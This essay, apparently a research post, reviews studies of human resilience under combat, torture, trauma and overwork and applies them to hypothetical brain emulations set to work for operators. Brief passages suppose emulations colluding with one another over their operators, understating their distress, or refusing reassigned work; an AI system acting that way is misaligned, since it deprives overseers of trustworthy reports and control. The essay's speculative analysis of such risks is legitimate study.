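The US Army entered the Second World War expecting to prevent breakdowns by screening out unstable men. *World War II*, a chapter of a RAND Corporation history of combat stress, reports that examiners rejected 1,681,000 men for emotional, mental or educational deficiencies. The Army discharged over 500,000 more on psychiatric or behavioural grounds between 1942 and 1945. It still had one diagnosed psychological casualty for every four men wounded. On Guadalcanal, early in the Pacific war, disabling mental conditions accounted for 40 percent of the casualties evacuated.

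In *War & Military Mental Health*, a history of twentieth-century American military psychiatry, Pols and Oak (2007) call the results of screening disappointing. But the interviews were cursory, and even Harry Stack Sullivan, the psychiatrist who first advised the draft system, expected them to catch no more than half of the men who would later develop psychiatric problems. Longer interviews might have caught more of them.

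Examiners did have one useful question, which was whether a draftee wanted to be in the service. Later studies found that a "no" predicted breakdown better than any other answer. John Appel, a psychiatrist who had asked the question himself, reports this finding in American Heritage's *Serving as a Psychiatrist in World War II*. It gives some support to the third step of the resilience argument, that people hold up better in a task they have freely accepted. But a reluctant soldier also has more reason to report sick, so a "no" may partly have predicted who would want to leave.

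By the end of the war, the Army had come to accept that any soldier could break down. Its official slogan became "Every Man Has His Breaking Point", and its doctors tried to work out where that point was.

### Sixty days in Normandy

The best-known timetable of how continuous combat affects soldiers comes from Swank and Marchand (1946), two army doctors who studied American infantrymen in the Normandy campaign of 1944. In their account, a typical soldier is afraid and makes mistakes for about a week, but he learns to tell dangerous sounds from harmless ones. He is then at his best for around three weeks. After about a month of combat, he is tired in a way that a night's sleep does not cure, he starts at every noise, and he can no longer judge which shells are coming near him. He becomes too cautious to be much use. In the last stage, which begins after about six weeks, he is slow, forgetful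 and indifferent, and may hardly respond to orders or shellfire.

After 60 days of combat, 98 percent of the surviving men had become psychiatric casualties. Popular histories have long repeated this figure. Duane Schultz, for example, cites it in an article for Warfare History Network without naming the study it came from.

The order of the stages is more believable than the 98 percent figure. Swank and Marchand relied on the patients they saw and the histories those patients gave, and nobody measured soldiers' performance day by day. The figure also applies only to men who had escaped death, wounds and disease for two months, in a campaign where few riflemen did. A doctor who counts any marked reaction to combat as a casualty will also get a higher figure than one who counts only men unable to fight.

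Swank and Marchand wrote that a substantial share of the men who broke down had been stable and willing soldiers. They complained that other doctors had begun to apply the term "combat exhaustion" to men who had never been in combat, which made it useless for separating stable and willing soldiers from the rest.

They thought that the 2 percent who did not break down tended to have aggressive psychopathic personalities. If so, a project that chose its volunteer for endurance alone could copy someone whom nobody should trust. The evidence is thin, because 2 percent of the survivors is very few men and psychiatrists of the 1940s used the word "psychopathic" loosely. Among the prisoners from Vietnam, the men who stayed well scored lower on antisocial traits. A cautious project would test for conscience separately rather than assume that calm people have one.

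### How Appel and Beebe counted combat days

Appel later ran the Army's preventive psychiatry branch, where he worked with the statistician Gilbert Beebe. In casualty returns from North Africa and Italy, they found that breakdowns were most frequent where deaths were, which suggested that danger was causing the breakdowns. To check, Appel spent six weeks near Monte Cassino with the medical company that received the Fifth Army's psychiatric cases, and examined more than a hundred patients. He found clerks and truck drivers with families and ordinary histories.

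Appel's memoir gives three figures for how long infantrymen lasted. The average soldier in North Africa had broken down by 88 days of actual combat. Medical and line officers surveyed by the Army agreed that a man was no longer effective after 200 to 240 days, because he had either collapsed or become so jumpy that he demoralised the newcomers. Appel and Beebe calculated that by 214 days every man had broken down unless he had already left combat for another reason.

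Most soldiers were lost to something other than mental breakdown. By 120 days of combat, an average regiment had lost half its original men to death, wounds, capture or disappearance, and by 200 days it had lost 90 percent. The calculation for day 214 therefore rests on less than a tenth of the men who started. The claim that all soldiers would have broken down by then assumes that the dead and wounded would have broken down like the few who were left. Perhaps they would have, but the most reckless men may have been hit early, and they may not have been the most fragile.

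The number 214 is thus too exact, and Appel was recalling it half a century later in a memoir that dates his visit to Cassino to 1942, two years too early. The range from the officers' survey is less precise but probably more reliable. It fits what the division psychiatrists called the old sergeant syndrome. Their patients were decorated men who had served at the front for a year or two and said things like "I'm the last old man left in my platoon." Their long service shows that they had been exceptionally steady, but they had also lost nearly all their friends by then, so it is impossible to tell how much of their collapse came from danger and how much from bereavement.

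The Normandy figure of 60 days and the Italian figure of about 200 need not conflict, because Swank and Marchand were writing about unbroken fighting, while Appel and Beebe added up days that often had gaps between them. The shelling may also have been heavier in Normandy. Nobody can now separate the effects of the gaps and the shelling, but another army in Italy deliberately scheduled breaks from combat.

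### Rest and a date for going home

According to Appel, the British Army estimated that a rifleman in Italy could last about 400 days in combat before he wore out, twice the American figure. The British attributed the difference to their practice of relieving men after 12 days or less and giving them four days of rest. American commanders usually kept soldiers in the line for 20 to 30 days, and occasionally for 80.

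A soldier who alternates twelve days in combat with four days out takes about 530 calendar days to reach 400 days of combat. If the British estimate is right, a soldier who spent a quarter of his time resting could fight for twice as many days as one who rested when he could. However, the two armies fought on different parts of the front, and the British may have counted combat days differently or had quieter sectors. It is therefore easier to accept that regular rest helped than that it doubled the number of days a soldier could fight.

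The effects of rest after a breakdown were less certain. Appel believed that treatment close to the front could return a man to combat if he broke down before about 200 days, but that a man who broke down later was finished as a soldier. Pols and Oak judge that the effects of treatment near the front are unclear. Appel adds that studies made years later found that the worn-out men had recovered after leaving combat and were functioning normally in civilian life.

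Army regulations at the time gave an infantryman no date for leaving the front, so he stayed until he was killed or injured, or the war ended. Appel and Beebe proposed a limit of 180 days of combat, and the Army adopted it for the last campaigns of the war. They told the War Department that the Army would lose very little manpower, since so few men lasted that long. The rule therefore released few soldiers. Its main purpose was to help the others, who could now picture an honourable way out. Appel does not say whether breakdowns fell as a result, so it remains a sensible guess that an end date helps.

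### Comrades and leaders

Breakdown depended on much more than exposure to combat, because units in similar fighting had very different rates of it. *World War II* gives a range from 3 to 54 percent. The 442nd Regimental Combat Team, made up mostly of Japanese Americans, had almost no psychiatric casualties in Europe. The 43rd Division, which had poor morale and weak leadership, lost nearly a tenth of its men to psychiatric breakdown in New Georgia in the Pacific. Sometimes a whole squad broke down together, and the companies that evacuated the most leaders also evacuated the most men.

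Herbert Spiegel, a psychiatrist sent to Tunisia to find out what kept soldiers going, concluded that men fought out of regard for their comrades, respect for a competent commander and concern for their own reputation, and that hatred of the enemy had little to do with it. "They seemed to be fighting for somebody rather than against somebody," he wrote. Albert Glass, the leading military psychiatrist of the next two decades, went further, arguing that the character of the group mattered more than that of the individual.

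If a soldier's resilience depends on his unit, that would be a problem for a plan to scan one hardy person, because the scan would not include the rest of the platoon. The comparison between units does not quite prove this dependence, since recruits and training also differed, and the same bad week may have caused both a leader and his men to break down. But differences this large are hard to explain by the men's temperaments, since the Army had drafted and assigned most of them.

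Another weakness of the breakdown counts is that men fall ill in ways their unit will tolerate. In the Rangers and the airborne divisions, which prided themselves on toughness, soldiers who broke down tended to develop physical symptoms with no physical cause. The Nazi leadership banned the idea of psychological breakdown, so German doctors recorded the same condition as a bodily illness. An emulation chosen for its toughness and surrounded by people who prized it might likewise complain of a fault in its virtual body when it was really afraid.

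### Why German soldiers kept fighting

In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz published the most influential study of comradeship in war. They used interrogations of prisoners to explain why German infantry had fought so stubbornly for so long in the Second World War. They attributed it mainly to what they called the primary group, the comrades a soldier knew face to face in his company. A soldier kept fighting as long as this group gave him affection, esteem and a feeling of strength, and was ready to surrender once it fell apart. They thought Nazi belief made only a slight difference.

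They did qualify this claim. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, notes that they allowed for a hard core of fervent Nazis and for a general faith in Hitler's good intentions that lasted until late in the war. Their evidence was also biased toward their conclusion, because German prisoners facing Allied interrogators had good reason to talk about their friends and keep quiet about their politics.

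Historians mostly accepted the theory for thirty years. Omer Bartov challenged it most sharply, arguing that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed the groups that were supposed to hold the army together. One corporal whom Fritz quotes wrote home in 1941 that his company had 75 percent casualties. Because the army kept fighting, Bartov concluded that something else held it together, and he pointed to years of Nazi schooling and propaganda. He also stressed coercion. According to Oxford University Press, the publisher of his *Hitler's Army*, the German military executed almost 15,000 of its own soldiers. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly twenty million men who served, but executions also frighten soldiers who hear of them.

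Bartov's argument from losses works only if a group takes a long time to form, and Appel's experience suggests that it may not. He spent three days with a front-line unit in Italy, felt deeply attached to the men at once, and became a stranger to them as soon as he received orders to leave. If strangers under fire can bond in days, replacements could have rebuilt German groups repeatedly. Elliot Chodoff's compromise, which Fritz also describes, seems closer to the truth. On this view, ideology prepared men for battle, and loyalty to comrades took over once they were fighting.

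The historian Thomas Kühne objects to the theory on moral grounds. *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* (2023) explains that he thinks it clears the ordinary soldier of Nazism by presenting him as loyal only to his friends. Even if Shils and Janowitz were entirely right about motives, comradeship steadied these soldiers in a war of conquest and murder. A team of emulations that worked closely together would probably become steadier too, but its members might put one another ahead of the people they worked for.

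### Sorting people by their symptoms over time

The wartime studies suggest that nearly everyone breaks down under enough pressure, while many psychologists now say that most people are resilient. Much of the difference comes from exposure, since few people ever experience anything like two months of continuous infantry combat. The rest comes from how researchers decide who counts as resilient.

The usual method is growth mixture modelling. Researchers ask the same people about their symptoms several times, ideally starting before the bad event. They then assume that the sample is a blend of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical path, and have a computer find the groups that best fit the answers. In a simple version, the score at time *t* of a person in a given group is

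score = (A + a) + (B + b) × t + error

where A is the group's average starting level and B its average rate of change, and a and b are that person's own departures from those averages. The computer estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Researchers try the model with two groups, then three and so on, and settle on a number partly by how well it fits and partly by whether the groups make sense to them. They call a group resilient if it starts with few symptoms and stays that way.

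Recent reviews cited by *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* put about 66 percent of people exposed to major stress in this group. Another 13 to 21 percent get worse and then recover, 9 to 12 percent get worse only later, and about 11 percent have severe symptoms throughout.

George Bonanno, the psychologist most closely associated with these findings, and his colleagues applied the method to American personnel deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan. They used data from a large health survey that began in 2001, just before those wars, with follow-ups in 2004 to 2006 and 2007 to 2008. Participants rated 17 symptoms of PTSD each time. The analysis covered 3,393 people who had deployed once and 4,394 who had deployed more than once.

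| Path of PTSD symptoms | Deployed once | Deployed more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Few symptoms throughout | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| Few before deployment, worsening after | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Moderate before deployment, improving after | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| High before deployment, staying high | 2.2% | no such group |
| High before deployment, improving after | no such group | 2.2% |

*Resilience and Other Reactions to Military Deployment* compares this study with research on Danish soldiers in Afghanistan. That research found that 78 percent had minimal symptoms from before deployment until up to two and a half years afterwards.

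The American study avoids a serious fault of the wartime research, since it did not start from patients and it recorded how people were doing before they deployed. But only 36 percent of those invited joined the survey, and fewer than half of those who joined completed all three questionnaires in full. People who deployed repeatedly did slightly better than people who deployed once, probably because those who were struggling did not go back. This kind of selection is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose people by trying them out first.

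Deployment also covers much more than combat. The researchers asked about five grim experiences, such as seeing someone die or handling decomposing bodies. Among people who had deployed once, each additional experience raised the odds of worsening symptoms by 44 percent, so someone who reported all five would have about six times the odds of someone who reported none. For people who had deployed more than once, the same calculation gives nearly fifteen times the odds. These data still fit the idea that people have a breaking point, but most of the people studied were far from it.

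The three-year gaps between surveys are also a limitation. *Longitudinal trajectories of comorbid PTSD and depression symptoms among U.S. service members*, which uses the same cohort, acknowledges that they may hide short-term changes. A sergeant who had severe symptoms for six months between questionnaires and then recovered would look resilient, but the operator of an emulation would care a great deal about such an episode.

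### The dispute over how common resilience is

Infurna and Luthar, two psychologists at Arizona State University, tested how far such results depend on the statistical model. In *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought* (2016), they reanalyzed data from a German household survey that Bonanno's group had used to study widowhood, divorce and unemployment. Quartz reports in *Most people aren’t resilient to life’s hardships, researchers find* that the sample included 1,214 people who lost a spouse, 1,579 who divorced and 2,461 who lost a job between 1984 and 2011. The study measured their satisfaction with life.

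Infurna and Luthar also found that the resilient were the largest group when they used what they took to be the original settings. They then relaxed the earlier models' assumptions that how well people were doing after the event varied equally within every group, and that everyone in a group changed at the same rate (b = 0 in the formula above). With these changes, the resilient became the smallest group for all three events. Their share fell from 81 percent to about 48 percent for unemployment, according to ASU News' *Natural resilience to major life stressors not as common as thought*.

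Letting people change at different rates makes the model more realistic, but it can also blur the groups. The result may be a compact group of very steady people and a loose group of everyone else, including some who would have counted as resilient under the stricter model. And when there are only two groups, the smaller can hold nearly half the sample, so resilience can be a minority response at 48 percent without being rare.

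Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016), in *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, raised three objections to the reanalysis. First, they said it had used different years, people and settings, and so had never reproduced their results. Second, they said it sorted people into groups less clearly. Entropy, which equals 1 when each person plainly belongs to one group, was 0.77 in their model of job loss and 0.62 in the new one. Third, they found the results implausible. In their own analysis, the groups moved apart by as much as five points on the satisfaction scale when the hardship occurred, but in the reanalysis no group moved by more than one. Decades of work on grief had also shown that 10 to 15 percent of bereaved people suffer badly for years, and the new model had no such group.

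The third objection is the strongest, because a model of bereavement is incomplete if it includes no one whose grief lasts. But it does not show that the high percentages are right. If a reasonable change in assumptions can move the resilient share from four fifths to a half, neither number is a fact about human nature in the way a death rate is. Infurna, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding adaptive responses to adversity*, still point to limits in the concepts and methods behind the belief that most people adapt well.

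How many people count as resilient also depends on what researchers measure. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of 421 people who lost a spouse, in which 66 percent were resilient in life satisfaction but only 19 percent in negative feelings. A widowed person can be satisfied with life overall and still feel wretched much of the time. Only 8 percent were resilient on all five of the study's measures of mental and physical health.

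Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno concede that resilience is not common when the stressor is prolonged, which matters more for emulations than the percentages do. Widowhood and job loss happen suddenly and are followed by a long time to adapt, whereas an emulation's hardship, if it had one, might be there every day. A high percentage also would not help a project decide which volunteers to choose. Bonanno and colleagues accept in a 2024 review that the known correlates of resilience are of limited use in predicting who will be resilient next time.

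### Doctors who work through the night

Researchers have also grouped first-year doctors by how their symptoms changed over time. *Identifying Mobile Sensing Indicators of Stress-Resilience* looked for doctors whose depression scores changed little over the year. But a doctor whose mood is stable may still write the wrong dose at five in the morning, and someone has to observe the doctor's work to detect such errors.

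In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, at a Boston hospital. The interns alternated between a traditional schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more and one that limited shifts to about 16 hours. For the second schedule, the hospital added a fourth intern to share the work of three. Observers followed the interns, and doctors who did not know which schedule applied judged the incidents.

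Interns on the traditional schedule made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100 on the shorter one. Their rate of serious diagnostic errors was more than five times as high. A companion study by Lockley and colleagues (2004) found that the shorter schedule cut the working week from about 85 hours to 65 and gave interns nearly six more hours of sleep a week. Their attention lapses on night duty, detected from slow eye movements, fell by more than half.

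American regulators later limited interns to 16-hour shifts, and two large trials tested whether hospitals could safely relax the rules. The FIRST trial, which Bilimoria and colleagues reported in 2016, randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to keep the limits on shift length and time off between shifts or to follow a flexible policy that waived them. Both groups kept the limit of 80 hours a week on average. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1 percent died or had a serious complication in the flexible programmes and 9.0 percent in the standard ones. The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison across 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber and colleagues (2019) found that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard ones. These results ruled out a disadvantage of one percentage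 point for the flexible programmes, which was the margin the trial was designed to test.

These results can be reconciled because the trials changed different things. The Boston schedule cut twenty hours of work a week, while the later trials mostly rearranged the same hours. When Basner and colleagues (2019) measured sleep in iCOMPARE, interns in the flexible programmes averaged 6.85 hours a day and those in the standard programmes 7.03, a difference of just over an hour a week. The trial could not establish that interns in the flexible programmes were as alert as those in the standard ones.

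The studies also measured different outcomes. There are usually nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors who can catch an intern's mistake before it kills a patient, and the patient may recover even if they don't. Landrigan's observers counted mistakes that other people caught, but a count of deaths leaves those out. Even one percentage point, the margin in iCOMPARE, would be one extra death for every hundred patients. The large trials therefore show that hospitals can absorb a moderate amount of fatigue among their trainees, but not that tired doctors work as well as rested ones.

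Shorter shifts have a drawback, because doctors have to hand over their work more often. In FIRST, surgeons in training on flexible hours were less likely to leave during an operation or hand over a patient with an active problem. A later trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2020) in six children's intensive care units found the opposite of the Boston trial. Doctors made more serious errors when the hospitals abolished 24-hour shifts, at 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. But each doctor also had more patients on the new schedule, nearly nine instead of under seven, and the difference in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this workload.

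### Emulations that run without a break

A faithful emulation would get tired even if its virtual body did not, because sleepiness and the dullness that follows a sleepless night are states of the brain. Builders could try to remove the need for sleep, but that would alter the mind, and evidence about the original's stability would then apply to it less strongly.

The order in which soldiers peaked and declined is more likely to apply to an emulation than the 60-day figure. That figure doesn't predict when an emulation would fail, because fear of death did much of the damage in Normandy and an emulation at a desk might have nothing to fear. Swank and Marchand's soldiers were at their best between the second week and the fourth, shortly before they began to fail. A team that tested a new emulation for a subjective month could therefore catch it at its peak and approve it for years of unbroken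 work. Running the emulation fast would also hide the decline, because at a thousand times normal speed, 60 subjective days pass in less than an hour and a half.

A fast emulation can also rest in very little real time. At the same rate, eight hours of sleep take 29 seconds, and four days away from the front take under six minutes. An army that rests its riflemen must replace them in the trench, but few jobs would suffer if a fast emulation stopped for half a minute. An operator who needs constant cover could alternate two copies or return to a rested saved state, but each change requires a handover, because the new copy will know only what the old one wrote down about its shift.

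Tired doctors did limited harm because other people caught their mistakes. A team of emulations would have the same protection only if its members were not all tired at once. Copies of one person that started together and kept the same hours would tend to be at their worst together, and one might miss another's error. The operator would do better to stagger their rest and have someone else check the work. If the operator also rotates them, the wartime evidence favours moving whole teams together and setting an end date for their work.

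## Political activists tortured in Turkey

The higher breakdown rate among reluctant draftees is only weak evidence that a sense of purpose protects people. Turkey provides a stricter test, because researchers could compare people tortured for a cause with people tortured for other reasons. After the army seized power in September 1980, the authorities tortured thousands of political prisoners, many of whom had continued their political activity despite expecting to be tortured. Police also tortured ordinary suspects. Murat Paker and colleagues surveyed 246 inmates of a Turkish prison and reported in 1992 that 208 had been tortured for non-political reasons.

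### Activists who did and did not suffer torture

The psychiatrist Metin Başoğlu led the best-known studies. For *Psychological effects of torture* (1994), he and his colleagues interviewed 55 activists in Istanbul who had survived torture and 55 who had not been tortured. The groups were similar in age, sex, ideology, depth of political involvement and other stressful life events. On average, the survivors had spent 47 months in prison and reported 291 exposures to torture in 23 forms.

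Thirty-three percent of the survivors had developed PTSD at some time, compared with 11 percent of the other activists. At the time of the interviews, an average of about five years after the torture, 18 percent of the survivors (ten of 55) and 4 percent of the others (two of 55) had it. The survivors also scored higher for anxiety and depression, but within the normal range.

Başoğlu and colleagues found surprisingly little damage from the torture. They suggested that the activists' commitment, prior knowledge of torture, repeated exposure to it, and strong social support had protected them. But this comparison cannot show that commitment is protective, because both groups had it.

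### Survivors with no political commitment

Başoğlu's team tested the idea in *Psychological preparedness for trauma as a protective factor in survivors of torture* (1997). They compared the 55 tortured activists with 34 torture survivors who had no history of political activity, no commitment to a cause or group, and no expectation of arrest or torture. The non-activists had been tortured less severely but had more psychological symptoms. For example, 53 percent of them markedly avoided reminders of the torture, compared with 33 percent of the activists.

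The activists were better prepared than the other group and had better mental health, even though they were tortured more. The amount of torture therefore cannot explain the difference in mental health between the groups.

The researchers assessed preparedness through structured interviews about the survivors' lives before arrest, including their politics and whether they had expected torture. Less prepared survivors recalled more distress during the torture and had worse problems afterwards. The effect was modest, with preparedness explaining 9 percent of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 4 percent in general psychological symptoms. On its own, 9 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A political movement with thousands of members would benefit from an effect of that size, but an emulation project could predict little from it about how one volunteer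 would cope.

The comparison also depends on knowing whose torture was worse. Başoğlu later examined 432 survivors of captivity and torture, some tortured in war and some by their own state. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that PTSD was associated with sexual abuse and with cruel or degrading treatment, but not with physical torture. An earlier analysis of Turkish survivors by Başoğlu and Paker had found that the frequency of torture did not predict PTSD symptoms either. If more beatings add little harm once someone has had many, the activists' greater exposure was less of a disadvantage than it seems.

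### A second comparison with four groups

Between 1992 and 1995, Turkish researchers collected data on activists and non-activists, with and without a history of torture. *Rorschach Profiles of Torture Survivors and the Effects of Political Activism* (Alözkan, 2013) reports the results for 109 of these people. Higher scores in the table mean worse symptoms.

| Group | People | PTSD score | Depression score | Anxiety score | PTSD at some time |
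|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists, tortured | 26 | 31 | 15 | 32 | 34.6% |
| Non-activists, tortured | 25 | 39 | 20 | 35 | 44.0% |
| Activists, not tortured | 30 | 38 | 17 | 31 | not assessed |
| Non-activists, not tortured | 28 | 32 | 14 | 24 | not assessed |

Among the non-activists, torture survivors scored worse than the others for PTSD, depression and anxiety. Among the activists, torture survivors scored no worse than the others for PTSD and depression, and about the same for anxiety. This is consistent with political commitment protecting people from the psychological effects of torture.

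The diagnoses are weaker evidence of a difference between tortured activists and tortured non-activists. Nine of the 26 activists had suffered from PTSD at some time, compared with 11 of the 25 non-activists. Six activists and seven non-activists had it when they were interviewed. Differences this small could easily be chance. Oddly, the tortured activists also had lower PTSD scores than activists who had not been tortured. Torture is unlikely to have reduced their symptoms, so either the two groups of activists differed in some other way or the scores are too noisy for fine comparisons.

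The tortured activists had an average of nearly 13 years of schooling, while the tortured non-activists had fewer than eight. Alözkan adjusted the scores for age and sex but not for education, which may itself help people find work and make sense of their experiences after prison.

Recruitment could have exaggerated the difference too. The researchers found survivors through human rights organisations and through press announcements, which only left-wing publications and one Islamic magazine printed. Activists read such publications anyway, but a shopkeeper with no interest in politics would be more likely to contact a human rights organisation if the torture still troubled him. Activists who had broken down and left politics would also be harder to reach than those still involved.

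A later Turkish thesis, *İşkence travmasının nesnel ve öznel şiddetinin ve travmaya hazırlıklı olma derecesinin*, nevertheless found a similar pattern in 101 survivors, of whom 26.7 percent probably had PTSD and 14.9 percent depression. The activists had been through more kinds of torture than the non-activists, but were less likely to have either condition. Distress during the torture and low preparedness for it were the strongest predictors of PTSD. Since three sets of results agree, preparation and commitment together probably do protect people somewhat, but it is much harder to tell which of the two is responsible.

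### Belief, expectation and support

An activist who believes in a cause usually also expects arrest, knows people who have been arrested, and has friends who will treat a prison sentence as an honour. Most of the refugees from Turkey interviewed for *The psychological impact of torture and state repression in Türkiye* thought that their political or religious convictions had helped them. Many added that other activists' stories had prepared them, and one reasoned that if others had got through worse, they could too.

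Başoğlu and colleagues attribute much of the activists' resilience to expectation. They think stress does more harm when people can neither predict nor control it, and that earlier experience of stress works somewhat like an immunisation. In the thesis on 101 survivors, the activists had felt more in control during torture, and survivors who had felt a lack of control were more likely to be depressed. If expectation and control matter most, a well-informed volunteer who isn't committed to a great cause might cope nearly as well as one who is.

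Support from other people seems to have a separate effect. Başoğlu and Paker found that survivors who lacked it after their release had more depression but not more PTSD, whereas those who remembered the torture as more severe had more PTSD but not more depression. Support from friends may therefore explain the activists' better mood but not their lower rate of PTSD.

All of this relies on survivors' memories of their state of mind before they were tortured, and their lives since then could have changed those memories. A survivor who is coping well may remember having been ready, and one who has nightmares may remember being taken by surprise. Settling the matter would have required interviewing activists before their arrest. PTSD scores also measure only distress, so a survivor with a low score may still have given the interrogators the names they wanted.

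Commitment can also harm people by leading them into danger. *Investigation of the Effects of Violence Experience During Political Demonstrations* found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among politically active people than among inactive ones, the opposite of what the torture studies would suggest. The researchers attributed this to the active group's greater exposure to violence before and after the demonstrations. A dedicated emulation might likewise ask for longer hours and play down its distress, so its operators could not rely on it to tell them when to stop.

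### Accumulated trauma in the West Nile region

Research on refugees seems to suggest that resilience has a limit that no conviction could raise. *Psychological trauma and evidence for enhanced vulnerability for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Neuner, Schauer and colleagues, 2004) analysed interviews with 3,179 people in the West Nile region of Uganda and Sudan. Some lived in the Sudanese war zone, some had fled from it, and some were Ugandans who had had a fairly peaceful decade. Interviewers asked about 31 kinds of traumatic event, 19 that people might have experienced themselves and 12 that they might have witnessed. The researchers counted kinds of event rather than individual events because many people had been through some kinds too often to count.

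Of those who reported no more than three kinds of trauma, 23 percent met the criteria for PTSD. The proportion rose almost in a straight line with the number of kinds, and all 58 people who reported 28 or more had PTSD. Neuner and colleagues concluded that anyone would develop the disorder after enough trauma, much as army doctors had concluded about soldiers in combat. *Gender differences in response to war-related trauma and posttraumatic stress disorder*, a study of Congolese refugees in Uganda, also found that symptoms were more severe in people who had experienced more kinds of trauma.

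The 100 percent figure is not conclusive. If one person in twenty could go through 28 kinds of trauma without developing PTSD, a sample of 58 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including no such person, and an emulation project might need only one. Someone who says yes to 28 questions out of 31 may also be inclined to say yes to questions about symptoms, and people with PTSD may recall more events because they cannot stop thinking about them. The rise in PTSD rates with the number of kinds of trauma, seen across thousands of people, is better evidence than the rate at the top of the scale.

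Exposure to trauma predicts symptoms much less well when everyone in a study has already been badly affected. *Trauma exposure and refugee status as predictors of mental health outcomes* (Knipscheer, Sleijpen and colleagues, 2015) covers 688 refugees and asylum seekers referred to a specialised clinic. Symptoms were worse in those who had been through more traumatic events and in those without refugee status, but all the factors together explained only 11 percent of the variation in symptoms. In the West Nile survey, the number of kinds of trauma people had experienced explained about 24 percent on its own.

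### Whether the two findings conflict

The Turkish and West Nile studies measured exposure on different scales. The West Nile checklist counted beatings and torture as a single type of event. An activist who had endured 23 forms of torture would have said yes to that item and to some others, such as imprisonment, but might still have scored far below 28. The Turkish results therefore cannot show that purpose protects people at the top of the West Nile scale. The West Nile survey did not measure purpose, so it cannot rule out that purpose helps people with less exposure.

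Both findings would hold if purpose lowers the risk of PTSD at any given level of exposure while more exposure still raises it. In the simplest version, purpose reduces the odds of PTSD by the same fraction at every level. The odds are the number of people who develop PTSD divided by the number who do not. For illustration, the odds in the four-group study were 9 to 17 for the tortured activists and 11 to 14 for the non-activists. The activists' odds were about a third lower, though the difference may be due to chance.

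| Risk of PTSD without a purpose | Risk with a purpose, if it lowers the odds by a third |
|---|---|
| 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 95% | 93% |

On these assumptions, purpose helps most under moderate hardship and makes almost no difference under extreme hardship. Nobody has tested whether the reduction is the same at every level of hardship. But an operator would still need to give a committed volunteer tolerable conditions.

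### What purpose would require of an emulation

Torture confirmed the activists' beliefs about how the police treat people, but mistreatment would probably not confirm an emulation's beliefs. In *Appraisal of self social environment and state authority as a possible mediator*, Başoğlu's team compared tortured and non-tortured activists with 55 people who were not involved in politics. Both groups of activists thought worse of the police and the state and trusted them less. The researchers suggested that not believing in a benevolent state may have protected the survivors.

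A volunteer for emulation would presumably trust the people running the project, or would not agree to the scan. In this respect, the volunteer resembles an ordinary citizen who believes the police are there to help more than an activist. If the operators then mistreated the emulation, it would suffer and at the same time lose its reason for enduring the mistreatment.

The operators could reduce this risk by telling the volunteer before the scan exactly what the work would involve, since a copy would remember what its original had been told. But the first volunteer could not hear stories from people who had already been through the experience, as the Turkish activists did from one another. The volunteer's consent also would not cover uses that the operators thought of later. If a doctor agreed to be scanned to work on malaria vaccines and the operators later set a copy to work on advertising,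 the copy might still have the doctor's strong sense of purpose, which would now give it a reason to refuse the work.

Hiding the new use would keep the copy content only until it found out, which a capable researcher might well do. The operators would do better to tell one copy everything about how they use it and ask whether it still wants the job. If it says no, they should expect the other copies to refuse too once they know.

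## Loyal work for governments that imprisoned their own people

The American prisoners of war and the Turkish activists held out against the people who mistreated them. An emulation's operators would instead want a mind that kept working honestly for them even if it had reason to resent them. Some people have worked this way for governments that imprisoned them. The Soviet Union jailed many of its best engineers in the 1930s and then had them design bombers and rocket engines. The United States imprisoned its citizens of Japanese descent in 1942 and a year later asked the young men among them to volunteer for the army.

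### The Soviet prison design bureaus

Sharashka (plural sharashki) was prisoners' slang for a secret design bureau where convicted scientists and engineers worked under police guard. The secret police, the NKVD, arrested many aircraft and rocket designers in 1937 and 1938, mostly on invented charges of sabotage or spying. According to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016), the authorities executed many of the accused and cleared none of them until 1954 or 1955. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, spent about a year in a Moscow prison before running a design team while still a prisoner.

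Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, had a harder time. The police arrested him in June 1938, and in the summer of 1939 he reached a gold mine in Kolyma, the most feared region of the Gulag, the Soviet camp system. According to NASA (2013), his colleague Valentin Glushko seems to have avoided the camps by denouncing him, and the two men loathed each other for the rest of their careers. From 1942 they worked in the same prison bureau.

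Lev Kopelev, a literary scholar who spent years in a Moscow sharashka, described how a man became grateful to be there. In a passage quoted in Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, interrogators beat a prisoner until he knows that he is "no longer a human being but just a nothing". Then they send him somewhere warm, where people address him politely, feed him better than many free citizens eat and give him a mattress with a sheet. He only has to think and invent. He learns to chase away thoughts of home, because they make him despair.

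Nuriev, in *Labour equivalent to a feat*, uses archives and prisoners' memoirs to describe the prison design bureau where Korolev and Glushko worked, at an aircraft engine factory in Kazan. The bureau held an estimated 25 to 35 prisoners over its lifetime. They did the skilled design work, while 20 to 25 free employees filled junior posts. Each free employee signed a promise to talk to the prisoners only about work, and could not even ask their surnames. NKVD officers ran such bureaus, and many of them understood little of what the prisoners were designing.

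### What the prisoners produced

In 1944 the NKVD listed twenty major weapons and processes that prisoners had developed, including bombers, engines, radio systems and artillery. *Korolev Crater and Stalin's Weirdly Successful Tyranny* (2018) quotes a historian's finding that at least twelve of the twenty went into mass production, a high proportion by the standards of Soviet military research before the war. The most successful was the Pe-2 bomber, designed by a group under Vladimir Petlyakov. Soviet factories built about 11,000 of them. The plane began as a fighter escort, but Stalin wanted a dive-bomber, and Petlyakov redesigned it in 45 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It was fast enough to escape many German interceptors.

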